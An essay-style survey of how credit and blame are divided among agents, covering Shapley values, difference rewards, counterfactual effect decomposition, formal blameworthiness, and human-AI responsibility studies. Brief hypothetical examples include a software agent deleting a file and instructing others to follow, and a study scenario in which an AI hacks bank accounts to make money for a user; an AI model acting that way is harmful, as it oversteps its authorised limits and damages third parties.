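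In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P fails without either of them. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Donors who compare their counterfactual impacts may therefore choose P, which produces 15 units in total instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, which favours the better plan.

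Sempere also uses the invention of calculus as an example. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, neither had any counterfactual impact, but each has a Shapley value of one half. Counterfactual impact can miss harm in the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available, with the first release doing all the damage. Each could truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of it.

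The main reply is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. Suppose Bob has already paid for P and can't get the money back. Alice's $1,000 now produces 15 units if she gives it to P and 10 if she gives it to Q. If she halves the 15 because Bob shares the credit, she chooses Q, which produces 5 fewer units. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still "live". A defender can correctly answer that Bob is no longer a player, so Alice's Shapley value for P is the full 15, but with only one player the Shapley value is the same as the difference she makes.

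David Manheim defended shared credit in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, using vaccines as an example. Three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and both others fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, and Manheim worried that funders who looked only at these figures might back none of them. The Shapley value divides the full 87.5% equally, giving each team about 29%.

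In the discussion under the post, a reader showed that Shapley values can also mislead. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with either one or two teams, but 1 with three. With three teams, each team's Shapley value after costs is ⅓. If teams join whenever their share is positive, all three join, even though the third lowers the total by 1. Another reader objected that a funder would compare ⅓ with what its money could do elsewhere. That helps if there is something better to fund, but the third team should stay out even if there isn't. Sempere's informal proof that people who maximise their own Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total therefore can't hold in general.

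Manheim's better argument is that large funders can't treat everyone else's choices as fixed. If a funder pays for a programme this year, other donors may withdraw because they expect it to pay again next year. But that reaction is part of the difference the funder makes, so a good counterfactual estimate should include it. Predicting the reaction is hard, and Manheim acknowledges that Shapley values also require knowing other people's strategies. Côté and Steuwer raise a similar problem for campaigns against harmful customs, which may achieve little until enough people have abandoned the custom and then succeed all at once. A Shapley value would divide the credit correctly in principle, but nobody knows beforehand how many people are enough.

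The choice of players also affects these accounts. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000 for $100,000. If the government counts as one player, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The charity still looks much cheaper than the agencies, which spend about $17 per vaccination, but a less efficient charity could rank below them. Manheim calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct", but adds in a footnote that it is unique only once someone has decided whether to credit groups or individuals.

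The hospital's choice between the two measures depends on its purpose. If it is deciding whether to renew the AI tool, it should use the tool's leave-one-out effect, measured against whatever would replace the tool. If it relied on the tool's share of 40 instead, it could pay far too much. But if it is dividing a bonus it has already earned for finding 90 tumours, it should use the shares of 50 and 40, which distribute all the money, because the leave-one-out effects would leave most of it undistributed.

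Shares also prevent double counting, as *Shapley values an introductory example* points out. If the vendor reported the 70 tumours its tool can find and the radiology department reported the 80 it can find, their reports would add up to 150 tumours among patients who had only 100. Dividing a harm this way is more contentious, partly because whoever contributes most to a joint effort may also get most of the blame.

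## Effects that pass through other agents' decisions

When an AI advises and a person decides, different advice can lead to a different decision. Working out what would have happened with other advice therefore requires saying whether the person would have decided differently.

Suppose an AI on the invented ward recommends a dose of a strong drug, and a pump delivers it. The clinician sees the recommendation and decides whether to stay with the patient. One night the AI recommends a low dose. This looks routine, so the clinician leaves, and the patient does badly. A high dose would have worried the clinician enough to stay. The table shows the patient's health afterwards, scored from 0 to 100.

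| Dose | Clinician leaves | Clinician stays |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 (what happened) | 70 |
| High | 20 | 80 |

If we change the dose and assume the clinician would still have left, the patient's score falls from 40 to 20, so the low dose was good advice. But if we let the clinician react to the changed dose, the score rises to 80, so the low dose reduced the patient's score by 40 points.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) warns that letting the clinician react can mislead people who want to hold the AI accountable. Another treatment may look better only because it would have made the clinician act differently. But holding the clinician's decision fixed can mean imagining that the clinician leaves a patient on a dangerous dose, which this clinician would not have done.

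### Rewards for members of a team

Engineers met a version of this problem when they trained teams of agents. If every agent receives the team's reward, it can hardly tell whether its own action helped, because so many other actions also affect the result. From the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA developed what researchers now call difference rewards. Each agent receives

*D*<sub>i</sub> = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*<sub>−i</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)

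where *G* is the team's result, *z* is everyone's actions, *z*<sub>−i</sub> is the actions of everyone except agent *i*, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is a fixed action that replaces the agent's own. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's result.

In an early test from *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents choose a night to visit a bar that is worse when too empty or too full. The fixed action is not to attend on any night, which amounts to removing the agent. Many problems have no such neutral action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, also compare an agent's action with the average over its possible actions. They tested rewards based on both comparisons with 100 agents that each decided whether to include one faulty device in a combined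 instrument. Agents rewarded only for the team's result learned poorly, and those rewarded by comparison with the average action did best.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the comparison with an average action into deep reinforcement learning with a method called COMA. A neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *u*), the total reward to expect if the agents take the joint action *u* in situation *s*. The credit for agent *a* is

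*A*<sup>a</sup>(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σ<sub>u′</sub> π<sup>a</sup>(*u*′ | τ<sup>a</sup>) · *Q*(*s*, (*u*<sup>−a</sup>, *u*′))

where π<sup>a</sup>(*u*′ | τ<sup>a</sup>) is the probability that the agent would choose *u*′ after what it has seen. Nobody has to pick a default action, because the agent's own habits supply one. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward calculated from a learned estimate instead of a model of the environment. It remains a standard reference point. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the canonical example and adapts the idea to give more weight to actions that influence later responses.

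COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed only at the moment of the decision. *Q* averages over everything that happens later, including later decisions. On the ward, the clinician acts after the AI, so COMA would include the clinician's reaction in the AI's credit without showing it separately. If the AI recommends the high dose 90% of the time, its average score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. It gains 4 points for a high dose and loses 36 for a low one. The AI can use these numbers to learn which dose to recommend more often, but they always average to zero over its recommendations, so they can't be used to measure how much the AI contributes to the ward's results.

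### Blaming a team for its average performance

For accountability, we might want to divide all of a team's failure among its members. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several rules for doing this. They define the team's shortfall as the difference between the average result it could achieve with the best possible behaviour and the average it does achieve. They also calculate how much each smaller group of members could improve the result if everyone else carried on as before.

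In another invented example, a careless AI works with a clinician who can either double-check its advice or accept it.

| AI | Clinician double-checks | Clinician accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60 | 50 |
| Careful | 80 | 100 |

Double-checking is the right response to a careless AI, although it would waste time with a careful one. The team's shortfall is 40 if the clinician double-checks and 50 if not. Three of the rules divide it as follows:

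| Rule | Clinician's blame, double-checking | Clinician's blame, accepting | Total blame, double-checking | Total blame, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Average participation | 6.7 | 11.7 | 20 | 36.7 |

Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made alone. This gives the clinician a reason to double-check, but the total blame may not equal the shortfall, as with leave-one-out effects. The Shapley value always distributes exactly the shortfall, but it doubles the clinician's blame for doing the right thing, because it also depends on how the clinician's habit would work out alongside a careful AI.

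Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can distribute the whole shortfall, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents who make no difference, and guarantee that an agent never gets more blame for behaviour that works at least as well. Their own rule, average participation, takes the improvement that each group could have made, divides it equally among the members who make a difference, and averages over all groups. It may assign less than the whole shortfall, but never more. It also weakens the last guarantee, which covers only changes that leave the same agents able to make a difference.

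The Banzhaf value can give too high a total, as with the tumours. A fifth rule assigns as much blame as it can without assigning any group more than that group could have corrected. With the double-checking clinician, it assigns 20 points to the AI and none to the clinician, leaving half of the shortfall unassigned. In a simulation where the result could improve only if at least two of the four agents changed, this rule and marginal contribution assigned no blame to any agent.

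An investigator may also be unsure how the agents usually behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame, on the principle that it is better for guilty people to escape than for an innocent one to suffer. In their simulations, applying the Shapley value to a best guess of the agents' behavior typically blamed them too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoids this but leaves more of the shortfall unassigned.

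### What each agent knew when it acted

A rule for average performance doesn't identify who caused a single outcome, such as the patient's bad night. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied single outcomes of sequences of decisions by agents who may each see only part of the situation. Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us hold other facts as they were, including other agents' decisions. In the case of the two bodyguards, that meant imagining poison in a drink with no antidote, although the second bodyguard would never have poisoned such a drink. We make the same kind of mistake if we imagine the patient on the high dose but still keep the clinician away.

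Ranking worlds by how normal they are resolves the bodyguard example, but Triantafyllou and colleagues construct other sequences in which it doesn't help. Their definition adds variables for the information each agent uses and requires the test for a cause to account for the conditions under which the agent chose. They compared definitions on Goofspiel, a card game, with 12 actions per game. In most games, at least two actions failed this requirement under Halpern's definition, and at least three failed it under the but-for test. Correcting this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

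They also changed the measure of responsibility. In Chockler and Halpern's formula, the score falls as more other things would have to change to alter the outcome. An agent whose three mistakes would all have to be corrected could therefore score 1/3 for each, while an agent with one decisive mistake scores 1. Under the revised measures, an agent can't lower its score by increasing the number of its own actions that would need to change.

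### Dividing one effect between people and the patient

How much of the 40-point difference in the dose example comes from the drug, and how much from the clinician's reaction? Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2023 method uses three imagined worlds. In the first, the AI recommends the high dose and everyone reacts. In the second, everything happens as it did. In the third, the patient gets the low dose, but the clinician acts as if the AI had recommended the high one. The clinician stays, and the score is 70. Subtracting the actual score of 40 gives an effect through the clinician of 30 points.

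It is tempting to add the effect of the dose with the clinician's decision held fixed, which is 20 − 40 = −20. But 30 − 20 is 10, not 40. The high dose is harmful when nobody is watching and helpful when somebody is, so its effect depends on where the clinician is. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that the remainder is the effect of the dose when the agents have already reacted:

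*Y*(high, stays) − *Y*(low, leaves) = [*Y*(low, stays) − *Y*(low, leaves)] + [*Y*(high, stays) − *Y*(low, stays)]

80 − 40 = 30 + 10

The arithmetic works equally well if we change the dose before the clinician's decision, but then the dose accounts for −20 points and the clinician for 60. The theorem gives an exact division in either order, but choosing this one gives the clinician twice as much of the credit.

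Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the division on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, the clinician had followed a recommendation to put the patient on a ventilator. Giving drugs to raise blood pressure instead would have increased the chance of success by 82 percentage points. About 46% of that effect came from changes in what the AI and the clinician would have done next, and 54% from changes in the patient's condition.

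The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part further, because separate effects through the AI and the clinician can add up to the wrong total. In its experiments, the total was off by as much as 95%. The division could affect how much blame the clinician deserves. If the clinician couldn't have predicted how the AI would respond, the paper suggests leaving out the part that passes through the AI, which reduces the clinician's blame to 73.5% of the full effect.

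Other agents' reactions can account for most of an effect. Some alternative AI recommendations in the 2023 experiments would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, the clinician's reactions alone would have raised that chance by more than 75 points in nearly 40% of these cases. The clinician's reactions accounted for less of the effect as trust increased.

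The method can give an AI system that only advises no credit for the effects of its advice. In another experiment, a language model gave instructions to two simulated workers who fetched objects. When one worker picked up a different object, the model changed its instructions, but it received no credit for what followed. The method credits the worker instead, because an instruction changes nothing until a worker carries it out. The AI in the sepsis simulator gets a share because its treatment goes ahead unless the clinician overrides it. If it could only make suggestions, all the credit for its later advice would go to the clinician who followed it.

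### Skill, luck and the agent's usual behaviour

An agent's earlier actions also affect its own later decisions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit for an outcome among one agent's successive actions. Its main test separates skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start determines the reward whatever the agent does afterwards, so an agent that wins the toss should get no credit for its last action.

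To calculate the credit, Li and colleagues replace some of the agent's actions and simulate the run again. While the simulated run is in the same state as the recorded one and the agent takes the same action, they reuse the recorded result, including any random outcome. Once the runs differ, the simulation draws new results at random and the agent chooses again. If only the last action on the luck branch changes, the coin toss stays the same, so the reward doesn't change and the action gets no credit. They then compute the Shapley value by averaging over different sets of replaced actions.

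When the rewards contained no extra noise, several older methods learned the task as well or better. With moderate noise, the new method did best, because the same noise appears in both the real and alternative runs and cancels out. It was also the only method that still worked beyond ten steps on another task, which had a long chain of steps and tempting shortcuts. But it simulated 16 alternative runs for every real one, so it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

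The credit also depends on what replaces an action. Suppose an AI chooses among four drugs, only one of which will cure the patient, and a cure is worth 1.

| What replaces the AI's choice | Chance of the right drug | Credit for the right drug | Credit for a wrong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random choice | 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Older software | 60% | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| The AI's own usual behaviour | 95% | 0.05 | −0.95 |

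Li and colleagues use the agent's usual behaviour as the baseline for training, since that shows whether an action was better than what the agent tends to do. This baseline would be a strange choice for judging the AI's value to a hospital, because an AI that always chose the right drug would get no credit.

A small maze shows how the choice of baseline affects credit. An agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. If its actions are compared with random ones, nearly every step gets similar credit, because one wrong step would usually have ruined the run. Credit falls after the door opens, since a random agent might then reach the goal by chance. If the baseline is instead a reference agent that can walk towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that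 the reference agent would get wrong.

Drawing new luck after the runs diverge is also an assumption. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 80%, and a particular patient recovered on A. Under Li and colleagues' assumption, the patient would have had an 80% chance of recovering on B. Triantafyllou and colleagues' papers on the effects of reactions instead assume that luck has an order, so that a luckier draw never gives a worse result under either treatment. Anyone who recovers on A would then certainly recover on B. Both assumptions fit the same recovery rates, so we can't tell from the rates which is right. Li and colleagues can choose the convenient assumption because the choice doesn't affect which behaviour is best, but it can change the credit for one patient's recovery. In a simulation where they knew the right answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that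 assuming the wrong order could make their estimates much less accurate.

### Assuming that everyone else does their best

To work out what a group contributed to a bad outcome, Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that everyone outside the group does whatever makes that outcome least likely. This differs from holding other agents' behaviour fixed and from predicting how they would react.

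In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop 20% of the time, and the second car would have failed 60% of the time. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so only 0.88 is left to attribute to the cars. The Shapley value assigns 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The first car gets more because it had the better chance of preventing the crash.

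Mu and Najib describe each agent by a strategy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, not only the one that arose. This matters when one agent acts after another. On the ward, the clinician's strategy is to stay for high doses and leave for low ones. We can apply their method to the points the patient lost out of 100, and compare the result with that of a version that fixes only the clinician's decision to leave.

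| Who behaves as they did that night | Points lost, clinician's strategy fixed | Points lost, clinician's departure fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| AI only | 30 | 30 |
| Clinician only | 20 | 60 |
| AI and clinician | 60 | 60 |
| **AI's share** | **25** | **5** |
| **Clinician's share** | **15** | **35** |

If we hold the clinician's strategy fixed, the AI could have brought the clinician to the bedside by recommending the high dose, so the AI gets most of the responsibility. If we instead hold the departure fixed, no recommendation would have helped, so the clinician gets most of it. A hospital that wants the AI's advice to suit the people who receive it should hold the strategy fixed, because the AI has to take their usual reactions into account.

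## From causing an outcome to being responsible for it

When the patient on the invented ward did badly after a low dose, Mu and Najib's method attributed 25 of the lost points to the AI and 15 to the clinician. These figures would be the same whether the vendor had ignored ten reports of clinicians walking away after a routine-looking recommendation or nobody could have known that they would. Most people would blame the vendor only in the first case.

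*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories in which someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and be responsible without being blameworthy. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues propose that blame for an unintended harm depends on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so.

The ability to prevent an outcome is a poor guide to responsibility for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts people as responsible for an outcome if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. The paper describes an accident in which one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. If driving on would certainly have avoided the lorry, the definition makes him responsible for his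 own injury, although he was trying to obey the law. The definition can also be too strict. In Mu and Najib's example, two cars crash in the snow and neither brakes. Either car might have skidded even with its brakes on, so neither could have guaranteed that the crash would be avoided, and neither counts as responsible.

### What an agent knew and what caution would have cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame by what an agent could expect before it acted. Suppose it took action *a* when it could have taken *a*′, and a bad outcome φ followed. They first calculate how much more likely the action made the outcome:

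δ = max{0, P(φ | do *a*) − P(φ | do *a*′)}

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness = δ · (*N* − max{0, *c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*)}) / *N*

Here *c* is the cost of an action, which can include effort, danger or distress, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. In the paper's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but the cost of the alternative was so high that we don't usually blame him.

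Suppose the vendor of the ward's AI skipped a test on patients with kidney disease. The chance of a serious overdose was 12% without the test and would have been 2% with it, so δ is 0.10. If the test would have cost 30 units, the vendor's blameworthiness is 0.07 when *N* is 100 and 0.097 when *N* is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of this reduction in blameworthiness "somewhat subjective", and whoever chooses *N* decides how much the cost excuses the vendor.

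The formula can use probabilities other than the agent's own. If the vendor sincerely believed that the test would find nothing, its own probabilities would make δ zero. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart conditions, and one of those patients dies. They would use the probabilities the doctor *should* have had after reading the warnings. The formula takes the probabilities as inputs, so it can't determine how much a doctor or a vendor should have read.

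Blameworthiness is also specific to an outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would reduce the sixth person's risk of death to 20%, but the other five would still die. Ignoring cost, someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth person's death and none for the other five.

The measure works poorly for groups. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each can say that holding back would have made almost no difference, so the measure assigns each of them little blame for the collapse of the fish stocks. Sempere's ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2 could make the same excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing that blameworthiness among them using something like Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.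 They leave the details to further research.

Praise requires a different baseline. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, comparing this with every alternative gives Bob full credit for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare a praiseworthy act only with a default action, usually doing nothing. They also require the agent to have intended the good outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation intended to operate but did not intend the death. They work out intentions by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. It is far from clear that a tool for marking tumours has a utility function, so a hospital might measure the tool's contribution precisely and still have no basis for praising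 it.

### Beckers's definition for AI systems

Sander Beckers, who helped to develop the definition of harm based on a default utility, wanted a definition of responsibility that an AI system could use when making decisions. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets three conditions:

1. The agent had control over its action. For current AI systems, this covers any action that results from the program running correctly.
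2. The action caused the outcome.
3. The agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

The last condition is circular because it uses the word it is supposed to define. Beckers replaces it with a test on the agent's probabilities. There must be an alternative that would have made the outcome less likely, or left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to *cause* it.

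A firing squad shows why the test includes the probability of causing the outcome. Each of ten skilled marksmen is certain that the others will shoot, so each believes that holding fire would not change the prisoner's chance of survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula therefore gives each marksman a blameworthiness of zero for the death. Under Beckers's definition, each is responsible because each could have avoided being one of the causes.

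But an agent whose only aim was to avoid causing harm could be dangerous. Beckers imagines a bomb with two switches, each controlled by an assassin. The bomb explodes if either switch is on, but if the first is on, leaving the second off helps to trigger a detonator. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first switch will be on. By turning on his own switch, he reduces his chance of being a cause from 60% to 40%, but makes the explosion certain. Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties.

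Under this definition, an agent can be responsible for an outcome it could not have prevented. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. Smith would have died whatever Jones decided. Jones is still responsible, because the poison caused the death and Jones believed that Smith would live without it.

For the causal condition, Beckers rejects Halpern's definition of an actual cause and uses a variant of the NESS test from law. One reason is a case devised by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders the members to join him in shooting someone, and each shot is enough to kill. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader is a cause, since nobody would have fired without the order. Likewise, if a lead software agent deleted a file and told two other agents to delete it as well, only the lead agent would be a cause. Beckers's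 variant counts the followers as causes too.

Responsibility can also come in degrees:

*d* = P(*O* | do *a*) − P(*O* | do *a*″) + α · max{0, P(*a* causes *O*) − P(*a*″ causes *O*)}

Here *O* is the outcome and *a*″ is the alternative that makes it least likely. If several alternatives tie, *a*″ is the one least likely to cause the outcome. The number α sets how much causing the outcome matters apart from making it more likely. If all the firing squad's bullets strike together, each marksman's degree of responsibility is α, because the rest of the formula is zero. Beckers doesn't give α a value, so the marksmen's degree of responsibility depends on the value we choose.

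The formal definition also relies on the agent's own beliefs. If an AI's training data left out a dangerous combination of drugs, the AI would not be responsible for recommending it, however easily its maker could have found the warning. We would have to apply the conditions to the maker separately, and the maker might not have known either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to the lazy doctor handles this better because it takes into account what someone should have known. Beckers also sets aside responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on a ship.

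### Errors a doctor would have made anyway

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare a person making every decision alone with a process in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They consider the process blameworthy to the extent that it makes errors more likely than the person alone would, with a discount for the time or money it saves.

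They then classify each error as avoidable if the human alone would have got the case right, or inevitable if the human would have got it wrong too. They tried this on 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia.

| Error | Human alone | AI asked for help | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Right | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
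| Inevitable, unflagged | Wrong | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | Wrong | Yes | The human | 2 |

In the test, a stronger neural network stood in for the doctor and a weaker one served as the AI, so the counts illustrate the method but can't show how real doctors and AI systems would share errors. The counterfactual was also easy to obtain, since the stronger network could read any image on request. A hospital would need a doctor to read each disputed image without seeing the AI's answer. The counts also leave out any images that the AI got right and the stand-in doctor would have got wrong. The overall comparison includes those images, and the combined process had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.831, worse than the stand-in doctor's 0.896 alone.

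In a second case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. Qi and colleagues measured agreement with the official scores at 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. But the official scores came from human graders, so the human-only process had perfect agreement by definition.

Qi and colleagues object to dividing blame with Shapley values because an agent that contributes more to a task may get more of the blame. Suppose an AI reads 900 scans and makes 9 errors, while a doctor reads 100 and makes 5. If each could have avoided only its own errors, the Shapley value attributes 9 errors to the AI and 5 to the doctor, although the doctor was five times as likely to misread a scan. The objection is fair if we want to know who was careless, but we could answer it by keeping the Shapley value and changing the baseline. If a competent reader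 gets 2% of such scans wrong, we would expect 18 errors from the AI and 2 from the doctor, so the AI made 9 fewer than expected and the doctor made 3 more.

The objection also applies to their own rule, which assigns every unflagged error to the AI and the designer of the flagging. An AI that decides more cases by itself will therefore receive more blame. Under this rule, the AI and the designer were responsible for 156 of the 158 errors in the X-ray test.

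The stand-in doctor would also have made more than half of those 156 errors. Qi and colleagues admit that it may seem counterintuitive to hold the AI responsible for these, because flagging would have changed nothing. But they argue that responsibility should depend on the standards we expect of AI, and that an AI should always consider whether asking for help could reduce the risk of error.

It is fair to criticise the AI for not asking for help. Before anyone knew the answer, asking may have looked likely to improve the result, and an AI that doesn't ask in such cases will eventually cause an avoidable error. But the same criticism applies when the AI doesn't ask and happens to be right, so it concerns how the AI handles uncertain cases and has little to do with these 83 errors. If we also hold the AI responsible for the errors, a patient might reasonably conclude that a doctor's help would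 have led to the right diagnosis. It would be clearer to record that the AI should have asked for help and that asking would have made no difference.

The rule is also hard on the doctor. If the AI flagged every image, the 73 avoidable errors would disappear, but the doctor would become solely responsible for all 85 inevitable ones, even though some of those images may be too difficult for any reader. A vendor could therefore clear itself of responsibility by having the AI flag every image, though this would remove most of the reason for using it.

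### Adding duties to the record

Recording a failure that made no difference requires separate findings about what an agent did wrong and what it caused. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system that produces both for teams of software agents, robots and their human supervisors. It works in stages:

1. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals them into a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces.
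2. After something goes wrong, the system checks whether each command's intended effect actually happened and contributed to the outcome. A nurse's press on a button that arrived after the pump had stopped would drop out here.
3. It grades the remaining commands with Halpern's definition of an actual cause and a degree of responsibility. A required action that nobody took, such as a halt command, can also be a cause.
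4. It removes each supposed cause, runs the events again and discards the cause if the risk of the outcome doesn't fall enough.
5. It checks which duties each agent had and whether the agent broke them. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty *and* helped to cause the outcome.

Under the list of duties, the cook who could have unplugged the hospital's server is not responsible for the outcome, because the cook had no duty to unplug it. Audita can also report that an agent broke a duty without affecting the outcome, which would fit the case of the 83 unflagged X-rays.

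Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers attempted it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and measured each method's error as the total difference between its responsibility scores and the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
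| Audita, without the answers to the problems | 0.159 |
| Audita, with the answers | 0.170 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita, without the duties | 0.408 |
| A language model acting as judge | 0.589 |

These results depend heavily on what counts as a correct score. Du and Chen calculated the correct scores using the same combination of duties and degrees of responsibility as Audita. Under that definition, the aggregator shared responsibility with a solver in 95% to 98% of the failures, because fulfilling its duty would have prevented them. The judge could name only one culprit, so it had almost no chance of a perfect score. Without the duties, Audita did no better than the method of changing one step at a time.

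The definition also explains why Audita did slightly better without the answers. Sometimes a solver follows every rule, reasons consistently and still gets the wrong answer. The version with the answers counts this as a breach, but in the correct scores it is not one. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is itself a failure of duty would have to recalculate the whole table. The table shows that Audita applies its definition accurately, but not whether the definition is a good one.

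Audita doesn't consistently have a lower error than the Shapley value. With the weakest of the three models tested, which has 7 billion parameters, Audita had an error of 0.111 and the Shapley value 0.041. With the two stronger models, Audita's error was lower by 0.037 and 0.053.

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated factory accidents based on 42 public reports of accidents with robots. Audita made no errors on its main tests, but these again tested a definition against itself. The results for the language-model judges are more informative. In 300 accidents where nobody was culpable, the judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a robot injured a worker because nobody had sent the required halt command before the worker went in. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list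 of candidates included the agent that should have sent the command. The judges used an open model with 72 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better. Even so, a company that gives a language model an accident log and asks who was at fault should expect it to name someone even if nobody was at fault.

Keeping cause and culpability separate also protects agents that follow the rules. In 600 simulated incidents, dishonest insiders made an innocent agent a real cause of the harm. Audita reported the agent's involvement but never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

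The protection depends on how well the duties are written. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident fixed and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8% of the culpability findings flipped. They conclude that a verdict should always come with the standard behind it. But somebody still has to write that standard, and a vendor would have an interest in giving its own system few duties. *When No One Owns the Judgment* similarly argues that when people work with AI, a detailed trace can show where the AI influenced a decision, but it can't determine who is responsible if the decision causes harm.

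Audita also needs more records than most companies keep. When agents coordinated 31% of their work outside the signed channel, an average of 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible. On the original Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the 41% to 51% for judges using the same model. All the evidence comes from simulations and mathematics problems, and the method doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually without a definite incident.

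### How people judge humans and machines

People's judgements about responsibility will influence whoever decides what the duties are. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role in the losses at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. The average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

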